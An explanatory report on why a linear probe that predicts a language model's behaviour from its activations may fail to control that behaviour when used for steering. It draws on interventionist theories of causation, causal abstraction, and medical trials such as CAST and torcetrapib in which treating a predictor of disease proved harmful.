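# Why an internal representation that predicts an AI model's behaviour may not control it

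## What is the difference between predicting a behaviour from a model's activations and controlling it?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record or change while the model runs. A simple classifier can often predict from the recorded activations what the model is about to do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Researchers can sometimes alter what the model does by changing the activations. However, being able to predict a behaviour does not guarantee being able to control it, a mismatch that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call a "predict/control discrepancy" in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*.

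Prediction is enough for an operator who only wants a warning before the model gives a harmful answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes this point about safety filters, which have to flag danger but don't have to explain where it comes from. An operator who wants the model to stop giving harmful answers needs to be able to control its behaviour.

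### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one layer and one position.

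A layer in a transformer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

h(layer n) = h(start) + additions of layer 1 + … + additions of layer n

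Whatever one layer adds to the vector stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A single entry in the residual stream, such as the 817th, usually has no clear meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the network's weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different entries. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A direction is a vector of length 1 that can point anywhere in the space. The inner product of an activation and a direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far the activation extends along that direction. For example, if an activation has only two entries, h = (3, 1), and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), the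 inner product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes probes with extra non-linear layers, but most probes are linear, and a linear probe consists of a direction and a cut-off.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes a typical probe, which predicts whether a model will call a tool, meaning an outside program that does part of the task. Each training example pairs an activation with a label, which is 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it did not. The probe takes the inner product of its weights with the activation and passes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. This output is the probe's estimate of the probability of a tool call, and the probe predicts a call when it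 is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the probe gave a high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The trained weights, scaled to length 1, are a direction, and the inner product of an activation with that direction is its probe score.

Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other gives another direction, the mean difference, which takes less computation to get from the same labelled data. It can also serve as a probe, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it depends only on the two averages, whereas the logistic weights come from a search for the best classification of all the training examples; the two directions may therefore differ.

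Researchers test whether a probe has learned anything general by scoring examples that were not used to train it. The share of correct predictions depends on the chosen cut-off, so many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. The measure is common in medical testing, where *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, the two groups are runs with the behaviour and runs without it. Suppose three runs with the behaviour score 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3, and two runs without it score 0.9 and −0.5. The run with the behaviour scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC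 depends only on how the scores are ranked. According to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to a standard statistic computed from ranks.

Every number that goes into an AUROC comes from runs in which the researchers left the activations alone.

### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a vector w to the activation h, and the remaining layers then compute as usual. With strength a, h becomes h + a·w. In the toy example, steering with strength 2 turns (3, 1) into (4.2, 2.6). *Therefore I am. I Think* describes adding the vector to inject a tendency and subtracting it to suppress one, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also scale the added vector in proportion to the activation's length.

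*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares three ways to get the vector: taking a probe's weights, taking the difference between class averages, and optimising the vector directly without either.

Pushing a model's activations hard enough along almost any direction will change what the model writes, even if only by damaging its output, so a steering result means little without some measure of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measure these by comparing the model's next-token probabilities on a set of neutral sentences with and without the intervention. They take the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the intervention leaves the predictions on neutral text unchanged. They caution that two interventions with equal side effects on neutral text may still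 disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

Ablating a direction means subtracting the activation's whole component along it, so h becomes h − (h·w)w. The toy activation becomes (1.44, −1.08), which has zero inner product with w, and its component at right angles to w is unchanged. The experimenter then checks whether the behaviour changes.

Patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose a model calls a tool on one prompt but not on a second. The experimenter records an activation during the first run, inserts it at the same layer and position during the second, and checks whether the model now calls the tool. The experimenter can also patch only the activation's component along one direction and leave the rest unchanged.

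### From prediction to control

This report examines the inference that, because a probe accurately predicts a behaviour from a model's activations, moving the activations along the probe's direction will change the behaviour.

People often act on this inference. Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods frequently reuse a probe's direction, and Barez and colleagues give a trained probe's weights as one ordinary choice of steering vector. This is convenient because the labelled data and the direction already exist, and the only change is to add the direction to the activations instead of taking an inner product with it.

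Steering along w with strength a raises the probe score by exactly a, in any model and for any direction. In the toy example, the score goes from 2.6 to 4.6. Anyone who checks the intervention with the same probe, at the point where the steering was applied, will therefore always find that it "worked", which explains some of the appeal. But the experimenter calculates the score separately, and no part of the network receives it. The output depends on what the later layers do with the changed activation.

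John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the transformer architecture gives less support than it seems to for steering a model by adding a vector to its activations. Layers already communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, so adding one more resembles what a layer would do anyway. But the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation steps (which rescale the vector) are non-linear, and attention brings in information from other positions. A vector added at one layer therefore alters what every later layer adds, and no simple formula gives the total change. Hewitt accepts that additive steering works to some extent for some interesting concepts, but objects to treating this empirical finding as something that the design of a transformer guarantees.

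The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Common statements of it cover both detecting a concept and manipulating it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), for example, states that how far an activation extends along a direction reflects the strength of a concept, which allows both. If this held for every concept and every direction that a probe finds, we could infer control from prediction without further argument. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat the two separately. They credit a 2024 paper by Park and co-workers with separate statements for measurement (a linear probe can measure the concept) and intervention (adding a steering vector can modify it). Park and co-workers proved that a suitable choice of inner product connects the two statements,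 but their proof covers only the last layer, just before the network converts the activation into token probabilities. Researchers usually steer at earlier layers; Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, do so a little under halfway through the network. At those layers, the link between measuring a concept and modifying it is a conjecture that needs checking case by case.

To conclude that a probe's direction w controls a behaviour, we need evidence that later layers use the component along w when they produce the behaviour, and that the score and the behaviour don't merely have a common source. We also need evidence that pushing the activations along w changes the behaviour without disrupting much else, which is part of what makes a change a proper intervention, and that the effect holds on prompts unlike those in the training data. A high AUROC does not establish any of this. *Representation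 Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

### A hidden coin

An invented example shows how a signal can predict a behaviour well without controlling it. Before each run of a machine, a fair coin C is flipped. The machine then produces a signal S and a behaviour B, each either 1 or 0. S and B each match the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails) 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. An observer sees S and B but never C. In a language model, C might be a property of the prompt, S a probe score and B a refusal.

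S and B agree when both match the coin (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both miss it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. Over 1,000 runs the expected counts are these:

| | Coin heads | Coin tails | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, B = 1 | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| S = 1, B = 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| S = 0, B = 1 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| S = 0, B = 0 | 5 | 405 | 410 |

S predicts B well. Of the 500 runs with S = 1, 410 (82%) have B = 1, and the AUROC is also 0.82 if ties count as half.

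Now suppose somebody sets S to 1 on every run. The coin lands as before, and B still depends on the coin. B is 1 in 450 of the 500 heads runs and 50 of the 500 tails runs, for a total of 500 in 1,000. Setting S to 0 on every run also gives 500, so the behaviour occurs 50% of the time whichever value S is set to.

The two results differ because one comes from selecting runs in which S happened to be 1, and the other from forcing S to 1. Of the 500 selected runs, 450 are heads runs, but forcing S to 1 still gives heads only half the time.

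Suppose a second machine has no hidden coin. S is itself a fair toss, and B copies S 82% of the time. The observer's record would have the same counts in its last column: 410, 90, 90 and 410. But forcing S to 1 in this machine would produce B = 1 in 820 of 1,000 runs. Nobody could tell the two machines apart from recorded values of S and B, however many there were, whereas a few dozen runs with S forced to 1 would be enough.

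### Predictive and controlling directions

A direction in a model's activation space predicts a behaviour if differences between activations along it forecast the behaviour, and controls the behaviour if moving the activation along it changes the behaviour as intended, across the contexts that matter and with tolerable side effects.

A direction can predict a behaviour, control it, do both or do neither, and the coin machine can illustrate each case. S predicts B but does not control it. The coin does both: it matches B 90% of the time, and turning it to heads on every run would raise the share of runs where B is 1 from 50% to 90%. A second coin with no connection to the machine does neither. Suppose the machine also has a switch that sets B to 1 whenever it is on, but is off in all the recorded runs. The switch controls B but can't be used to predict it, because it never varies in the records,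 and a probe trained on those records would have no data from which to detect it.

A direction in a model's activations can predict or control a behaviour to varying degrees. Control also depends on how strongly one intervenes on the direction and how much damage to the model's other text one accepts. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, place in the network, definition of the concept and dataset. The claim "this direction controls refusal" needs the same details, because it might be true at one layer on short English requests and false a few layers later or in a long conversation.

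## What must be true for changing one thing to change another?

Interventionism is the theory that, roughly, X causes Y if a suitable change to X from outside would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward set out the best-known version in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. By this standard, the signal in the coin machine does not cause the behaviour, because forcing it to 1 or 0 made no difference.

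The usual example is a barometer, whose reading drops before a storm because falling atmospheric pressure causes both. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, points out that moving the needle by hand doesn't cause or prevent a storm.

### What counts as an intervention

Some deliberate changes give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who watches the atmospheric pressure and sets the barometer to match. Low readings still come before storms, although the experimenter chose every one of them. In another of its examples, patients recover faster after taking a drug that does nothing, because of the placebo effect. To exclude such cases, the entry lists four conditions on an intervention that sets X to test its effect on Y:

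- The intervention alone fixes the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
- The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The drug trial breaks this condition, since the experience of treatment helps patients whatever the pill contains.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who follows the pressure breaks this one.
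- The intervention leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those through which X itself acts on Y.

*Making Things Happen*, as quoted in Baumgartner's *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, also requires the intervention to be statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by another route.

These conditions use the word "cause", so they can't define causation for somebody who lacks the concept. Woodward accepts this, but argues that the circularity is harmless in practice. To check the conditions, we need to know how the intervention works and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y.

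Steering does not strictly meet the condition that the intervention alone fixes X, because the probe score after steering still depends on the prompt. Baetu notes in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that most biomedical experiments share this feature. For example, overexpressing a gene raises the amount of its product without fixing that amount. Baetu regards such "soft" interventions as legitimate, and there seems to be no reason to be stricter with language models. Ablation and patching along w are "hard" interventions on the score, because they set it to zero or to the value it had in another run.

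### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(B | S = 1) is the probability of B given that we observe S to be 1. P(B | do(S = 1)) is the probability of B when something outside the system sets S to 1. In the coin machine, P(B = 1 | S = 1) is 0.82 and P(B = 1 | do(S = 1)) is 0.5. In the machine where B copies S, both are 0.82.

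Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The operation do(S = 1) replaces the equation for S with S = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. For the barometer, one equation gives the reading from the pressure and another gives the chance of a storm from the pressure. Setting the reading by hand replaces only the equation for the reading, so the chance of a storm stays the same.

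The two coin machines gave identical records, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a short piece of algebra in which the same thing happens with equations. To adapt it to a language model, let X be some property of the prompt, Y a probe score and Z the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, with U and V standing for everything else that matters:

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

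Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V)

The new equation gives exactly the same value of Z in every recorded run, but Y no longer appears in it. The two equations for Z differ as causal claims. If c = 2, the original equation implies that raising the score by 1 raises the tendency to refuse by 2, and the new one implies that raising the score has no effect on that tendency. In the new version, U influences both the score and the refusal, much as the hidden coin did.

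Researchers can perform do-operations on a language model far more easily than on a patient. Baetu explains that comparing one system before and after a treatment works only if everything else stays constant, which is rare in biology because living things change over time. With a model, researchers can run the same prompt twice with the same weights and random seed, so the two runs differ only in the intervention and its consequences. It can be much harder to tell which variable the intervention changed.

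### How far a causal relation holds

Woodward calls a relation invariant if it still holds under some class of interventions on the things it relates. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and it will stay true if the weather changes. But it is not invariant in this sense, because putting a penny in my pocket does not turn it into a dime.

A generalisation can be broad without being invariant. As Woodward notes, it can describe many different systems correctly and still fail under intervention. If a probe remains accurate on ten new datasets, the relation between its score and the behaviour is broad, but it may still break when someone intervenes to change the score.

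A relation can also be invariant over one range of changes but not another. More water makes a plant grow taller up to a point, after which it kills the plant. The effect of changing X may also depend on the background, meaning the values of Y's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines a causal effect relative to a background, as the difference between Y's value when an intervention sets X to x and its value when an intervention sets X to x′ in the same circumstances. The background cancels out of this difference in a purely linear system, but generally not in a non-linear one.

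Suppose a behaviour has strength max(0, s + p − 5), where s is the probe score and p is another property of the prompt. (Many neural networks use this function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.) Steering raises s from 2.6 to 4.6. If p = 0, the strength is 0 before and after. If p = 2, it rises from 0 to 1.6, and if p = 4, it rises from 1.6 to 3.6. The same increase in s has an effect of 0, 1.6 or 2 depending on the prompt, and an average over many prompts would hide this variation.

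Under interventionism, X counts as a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y in the circumstances of interest. A direction could therefore count as a cause of refusals even if intervening on it changed them at only one strength and on one kind of prompt, which is much less than we need from a controlling direction.

### Ambiguous manipulation

Most accounts of intervention assume that it doesn't matter how one sets X to a given value. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show that this assumption can fail when X is a quantity calculated from other variables. Their example is total cholesterol, which they treat as a combination of HDL and LDL cholesterol. They suppose that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it (later drug trials put the benefit of raising HDL in doubt), and they choose these invented probabilities:

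| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor wants to lower a patient's total cholesterol from high to medium. The effect on the patient's risk of heart disease depends on whether LDL or HDL falls. If LDL falls, the risk drops from 30% to 10%. If HDL falls, the risk rises to 80%. The observed rate of heart disease among all people with medium total cholesterol is different again, at about 61%, because most of them have the harmful combination of high LDL and low HDL.

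A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem. As Spirtes and Scheines observe, nothing in the results would indicate that they depended on how the drug lowered the total. A trial of another drug might give the opposite result.

They also describe a case in which the ambiguity does no harm. If the risk of heart disease were 30% for both combinations that give a medium total, it wouldn't matter which component changed, and the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease would be determinate. Its effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone could still be ambiguous.

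### The many ways to raise a probe score

A probe score is also a quantity calculated from other variables, and it combines thousands of them where total cholesterol combines two. Take the toy activation h = (3, 1) and direction w = (0.6, 0.8) again, with a score of 2.6. Each of the following pushes raises the score to 4.6. Suppose that the later layers produce the behaviour in proportion to the first entry of the activation alone:

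| Push | New activation | What stays fixed | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | (4.2, 2.6) | The component at right angles to w | +1.2 |
| (3.33, 0) | (6.33, 1) | The second entry | +3.33 |
| (0, 2.5) | (3, 3.5) | The first entry | 0 |
| (−2, 4) | (1, 5) | Twice the first entry plus the second | −2 |

So "raise the score by 2" can strengthen the behaviour, leave it alone or weaken it.

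In general, a push v raises the score by a whenever w·v = a. Every such push has the form a·w + u, where u is any vector at right angles to w. In a space of d dimensions, the choices of u fill d − 1 dimensions, so for an activation with 4,096 entries, a 4,095-dimensional set of pushes raises the score by the same amount.

If the behaviour responds to the activation linearly, as r·h for some vector r, the push changes it by

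a(r·w) + r·u

All the pushes have the same effect only if r·u is zero for every u at right angles to w, which requires r to be a multiple of w. This corresponds to the case where only total cholesterol matters. If r is not a multiple of w, we can produce any change in the behaviour, positive or negative, by choosing a suitable u.

Ordinary steering uses u = 0, which gives the shortest of these pushes. That is a reasonable convention, but the probe's accuracy doesn't support it. When a different prompt raises the score, it usually also moves the activation at right angles to w, and those changes may be what produces the behaviour.

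Adding 2w at layer 15, at every position, is a definite intervention, just as giving a particular drug at a particular dose is. A successful experiment shows that adding this vector has this effect. Baetu similarly argues that in laboratory work, if we can't show that an intervention affected only its target, we may still conclude that the intervention mattered, but not that the target did.

### Fat-handed interventions

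An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but anyone who moved the moon by bringing another massive object near it would also disturb the tides with that object's gravity. Baetu gives a laboratory example in which researchers add a virus to cells by gently shaking the mixture. They shake the control cells too, in case the shaking has an effect of its own.

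Steering can be fat-handed even when it moves the activation exactly along w. Suppose w is a probe direction for "this request is harmful" and a researcher wants to change only the model's assessment of harm. In the toy example, the component of h at right angles to w has length 1.8, which is 57% of the activation's total length. Adding 10w leaves that component at 1.8 but makes the activation four times as long, so the component falls to 14% of the total. If the next step in the network rescales the activation to a standard length, that component shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. The later layers then receive a stronger harm signal and a much weaker version of everything else the activation encoded.

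A researcher who counts only harmful instructions will record a success even if the model stopped giving them because it can no longer write a coherent sentence.

### Can a calculated score cause anything?

Baumgartner presents an argument which, if it applied to probes, would mean that no score causes any behaviour. The original subject is mind and brain. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on physical states, meaning that the mental state can't change unless the physical state does, although the two are not identical. A probe score has a similar relation to the activation. Applied to a probe, the argument runs as follows:

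1. The score causes the behaviour only if an intervention on the score is possible.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of the behaviour that does not act through the score.
3. The activation causes the behaviour, and it does not act through the score, which is only a calculation from it.
4. Nothing can change the score without changing the activation.
5. So no intervention on the score is possible, and the score causes nothing.

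Baumgartner considers the argument valid but rejects its conclusion about minds, and so infers that one of the premises must be rejected. One option is to weaken the interventionist definition so that it applies only where interventions are possible. Baumgartner finds this unhelpful, because the definition would then not apply to the disputed cases. Another is to deny that the higher-level property is distinct from the lower-level one.

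Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. Baetu quotes a later version of the reply, which also uses cholesterol. Total cholesterol is by definition HDL plus LDL. If we had to hold HDL and the total fixed while changing LDL, we could not change LDL, and we would have to conclude that it doesn't cause heart disease. Woodward therefore applies the conditions on interventions only to variables with causal or merely statistical links to X and Y, and exempts those linked by definition or supervenience. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its lower-level basis at the same time, and that this basis is not a rival cause to control for.

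Baetu objects that exempting these variables permits fat-handed interventions, which change two things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Baetu also argues that a definition is only a convention. We could define "total cholesterol" as any function of HDL and LDL, and we would learn nothing about the body from our choice.

For a linear probe, Woodward seems to be right about the general objection. We can rotate the axes of the activation space so that one of them lies along w. The score is then one of the d numbers that make up the activation, and we can change it while the other d − 1 stay fixed. But Baetu's complaint about arbitrary definitions applies fully to probes, because any vector w defines a score, including one chosen at random. Whether a particular score is worth treating as a cause depends on how the later layers respond to the activation. A central idea in Woodward's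 work on higher-level explanation is "conditional irrelevance", which holds when the lower-level details make no further difference once we know the value of the higher-level variable. A probe score would meet this condition if every activation with the same score led to the same behaviour. The linear example met it only when r was a multiple of w.

### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a more demanding test, based on a theory called causal abstraction. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that could solve the task, then checks whether parts of the network play the same causal roles as the algorithm's variables.

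Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, illustrate the method with a small network that receives four items and has to report whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm computes L (are the first two equal?) and R (are the last two equal?) and answers yes if L and R agree. To test whether some part of the activation plays the role of L, the researcher takes these steps:

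1. Choose a base input on which both pairs are equal. L and R are both true, so the algorithm answers yes.
2. Choose a second input on which the first two items differ, so L is false.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the value of L from the second input. L and R now disagree, and the answer becomes no.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly encodes L with the same part from the second run. Check whether the network also answers no.

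Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. To find the right part of the activation, Geiger and colleagues train a rotation of the activation space, adjusting it until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The rotation is therefore optimized for causal influence from the start, whereas a probe is trained to predict L. The method also avoids some of the ambiguity in "raise the score", because the swapped values come from real runs and the remaining rotated coordinates stay fixed.

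A rotation is a linear map, but the theory permits any reversible map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is trivial. Their theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
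- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some map makes the network match the algorithm on every swap. The proof relies on each activation identifying its input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, then give the network an activation that produces that answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues compare the result to an extreme form of overfitting.

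They also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and a task in which the model reads about two named people and must work out which one receives something from the other. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With a linear map, by contrast, accuracy approached 100% only as the model learned the task.

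The flexible maps did much worse when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data, so testing on new material exposes at least some of these empty successes. Sutter and colleagues lean towards trusting linear maps more, but admit they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

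A single direction w can do much less of the computation itself than an eight-layer map can. If swapping only the component along w changes the behaviour as predicted, on prompts that weren't used to choose w, then the model's later layers probably produce the change, although patching can mislead in other ways.

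## What happened when medicine treated predictors of disease as targets for treatment?

Medical researchers have run many randomised trials, with thousands of patients, to test whether treating a predictor of disease controls the disease. A disease may take years to kill or disable someone, so a trial that waits for those outcomes is slow and expensive. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that the cost gives researchers a strong incentive to measure something quicker than how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Researchers call these substitute measurements surrogate endpoints, and common ones include blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size.

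The simplest argument for relying on a surrogate is that people with worse surrogate readings have worse outcomes, so a drug that improves the reading should help them. This reasoning has led to some very good treatments, but also to some that killed patients.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400.

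Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats subsided. They did in 1,727 (75%) of the 2,309 patients recruited, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so they already knew that treatment could improve the predictor in every patient they randomised.

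After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
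| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Non-fatal heart attacks, fainting and heart failure were about equally common in the two groups. So the drugs may have made a new heart attack harder to survive without making one more likely, but the investigators did not establish a mechanism.

The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second phase, CAST-II. They changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, for example by enrolling only people who had had a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In August 1991 they stopped this phase early too, again because of excess deaths.

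Damaged heart muscle may cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, which would explain the original correlation. In that case, suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths, just as forcing the signal did nothing in the coin machine. But the drugs were worse than no treatment, so they must also have harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. A doctor who looked only at the heart monitor would have concluded that the treatment was working.

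### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. NEJM Journal Watch notes that low HDL still predicts coronary events in patients whose LDL cholesterol is low because they take a statin.

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL (low-density lipoprotein) by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL (Barter, 2009, *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management*). Blocking CETP also slowed the clogging of arteries in rabbits. But imaging trials in people found no effect on the fatty deposits in their arteries.

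The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib on 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. They all took atorvastatin, a statin, and a randomly chosen half took torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group, both changes in the desired direction.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but ended in December 2006 after a median of 550 days. By then 93 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 taking atorvastatin alone. The risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher.

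Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, so it was a fat-handed intervention in the sense of the last section. Aldosterone is a better candidate than blood pressure for the cause of the harm. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality. Among patients taking torcetrapib, the risk of death was higher in those whose potassium fell by more than the median amount, and aldosterone typically lowers potassium. But the potassium comparison is only a correlation between patients, and the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

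ILLUMINATE therefore showed that torcetrapib was harmful, but not whether raising HDL protects the heart. Higher HDL might have had a small benefit that was outweighed by harm from the drug's other effects, or it might have had no effect.

### Does HDL protect the heart?

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance determines which. If one version of a gene raises HDL and does nothing else, comparing people with and without it resembles a randomised trial that starts at conception. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, needs a gene variant that satisfies three conditions:

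- People with the variant have a different level of the biomarker.
- The variant is not associated with other causes of the disease.
- The variant affects the disease only through the biomarker.

These conditions closely resemble those that Woodward places on an intervention.

In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight, Peloso and colleagues studied a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had 0.14 mmol/L (0.29 standard deviations) more HDL cholesterol than non-carriers. The two groups did not differ detectably in LDL, triglycerides (another blood fat), blood pressure, weight or several other risk factors.

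In ordinary observational data, each extra standard deviation of HDL multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 0.62. If HDL caused the whole of that difference, carriers' odds should be lower by a factor of

0.62^0.29 ≈ 0.87

which is a 13% reduction. Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. The odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11. Carriers had essentially the same risk as everybody else.

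For a second test they combined 14 common variants that affect HDL but not LDL or triglycerides. They also made a score from 13 variants that affect only LDL, as a check on the method:

| Odds ratio for a heart attack, per standard deviation | HDL | LDL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observation | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) |
| Genetic score | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

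Without the LDL column, the null result for HDL might only have meant that the method was too weak to detect a cause. The genetic estimate of LDL's effect was larger than the observational one, perhaps because genes affect LDL levels for a lifetime.

Choosing variants that affected only HDL was also important. Voight and colleagues had looked at 15 HDL-associated variants one at a time, and six of them were associated with a lower risk of heart attack. But all six also changed LDL or triglycerides, so a researcher who had stopped there could easily have credited HDL with their effect.

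The result is limited because nobody can check a variant for every possible side effect, and the confidence interval for the HDL score is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. Voight and colleagues concluded only that some genetic mechanisms that raise HDL don't reduce heart attacks. Raising HDL another way might still work, because the effect could depend on how it is raised, just as the effect of changing total cholesterol depends on which component changes.

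Other genetic evidence mostly agrees. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a Danish study of people with ABCA1 mutations that lower HDL by 17 mg/dL. In one of the cohorts, having HDL that much lower was associated with a 70% higher risk of heart disease, yet people with the mutations showed no clear increase in risk (odds ratio 0.93, 0.53 to 1.62). *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes a SCARB1 variant that raises both HDL and the risk of heart disease. Its best evidence that HDL does protect against heart disease comes from two common variants that weaken CETP, raise HDL and are associated with less heart disease. Voight and colleagues also found a slightly lower risk (4%) with one CETP variant, but that variant lowers LDL as well, so it's unclear which change is responsible.

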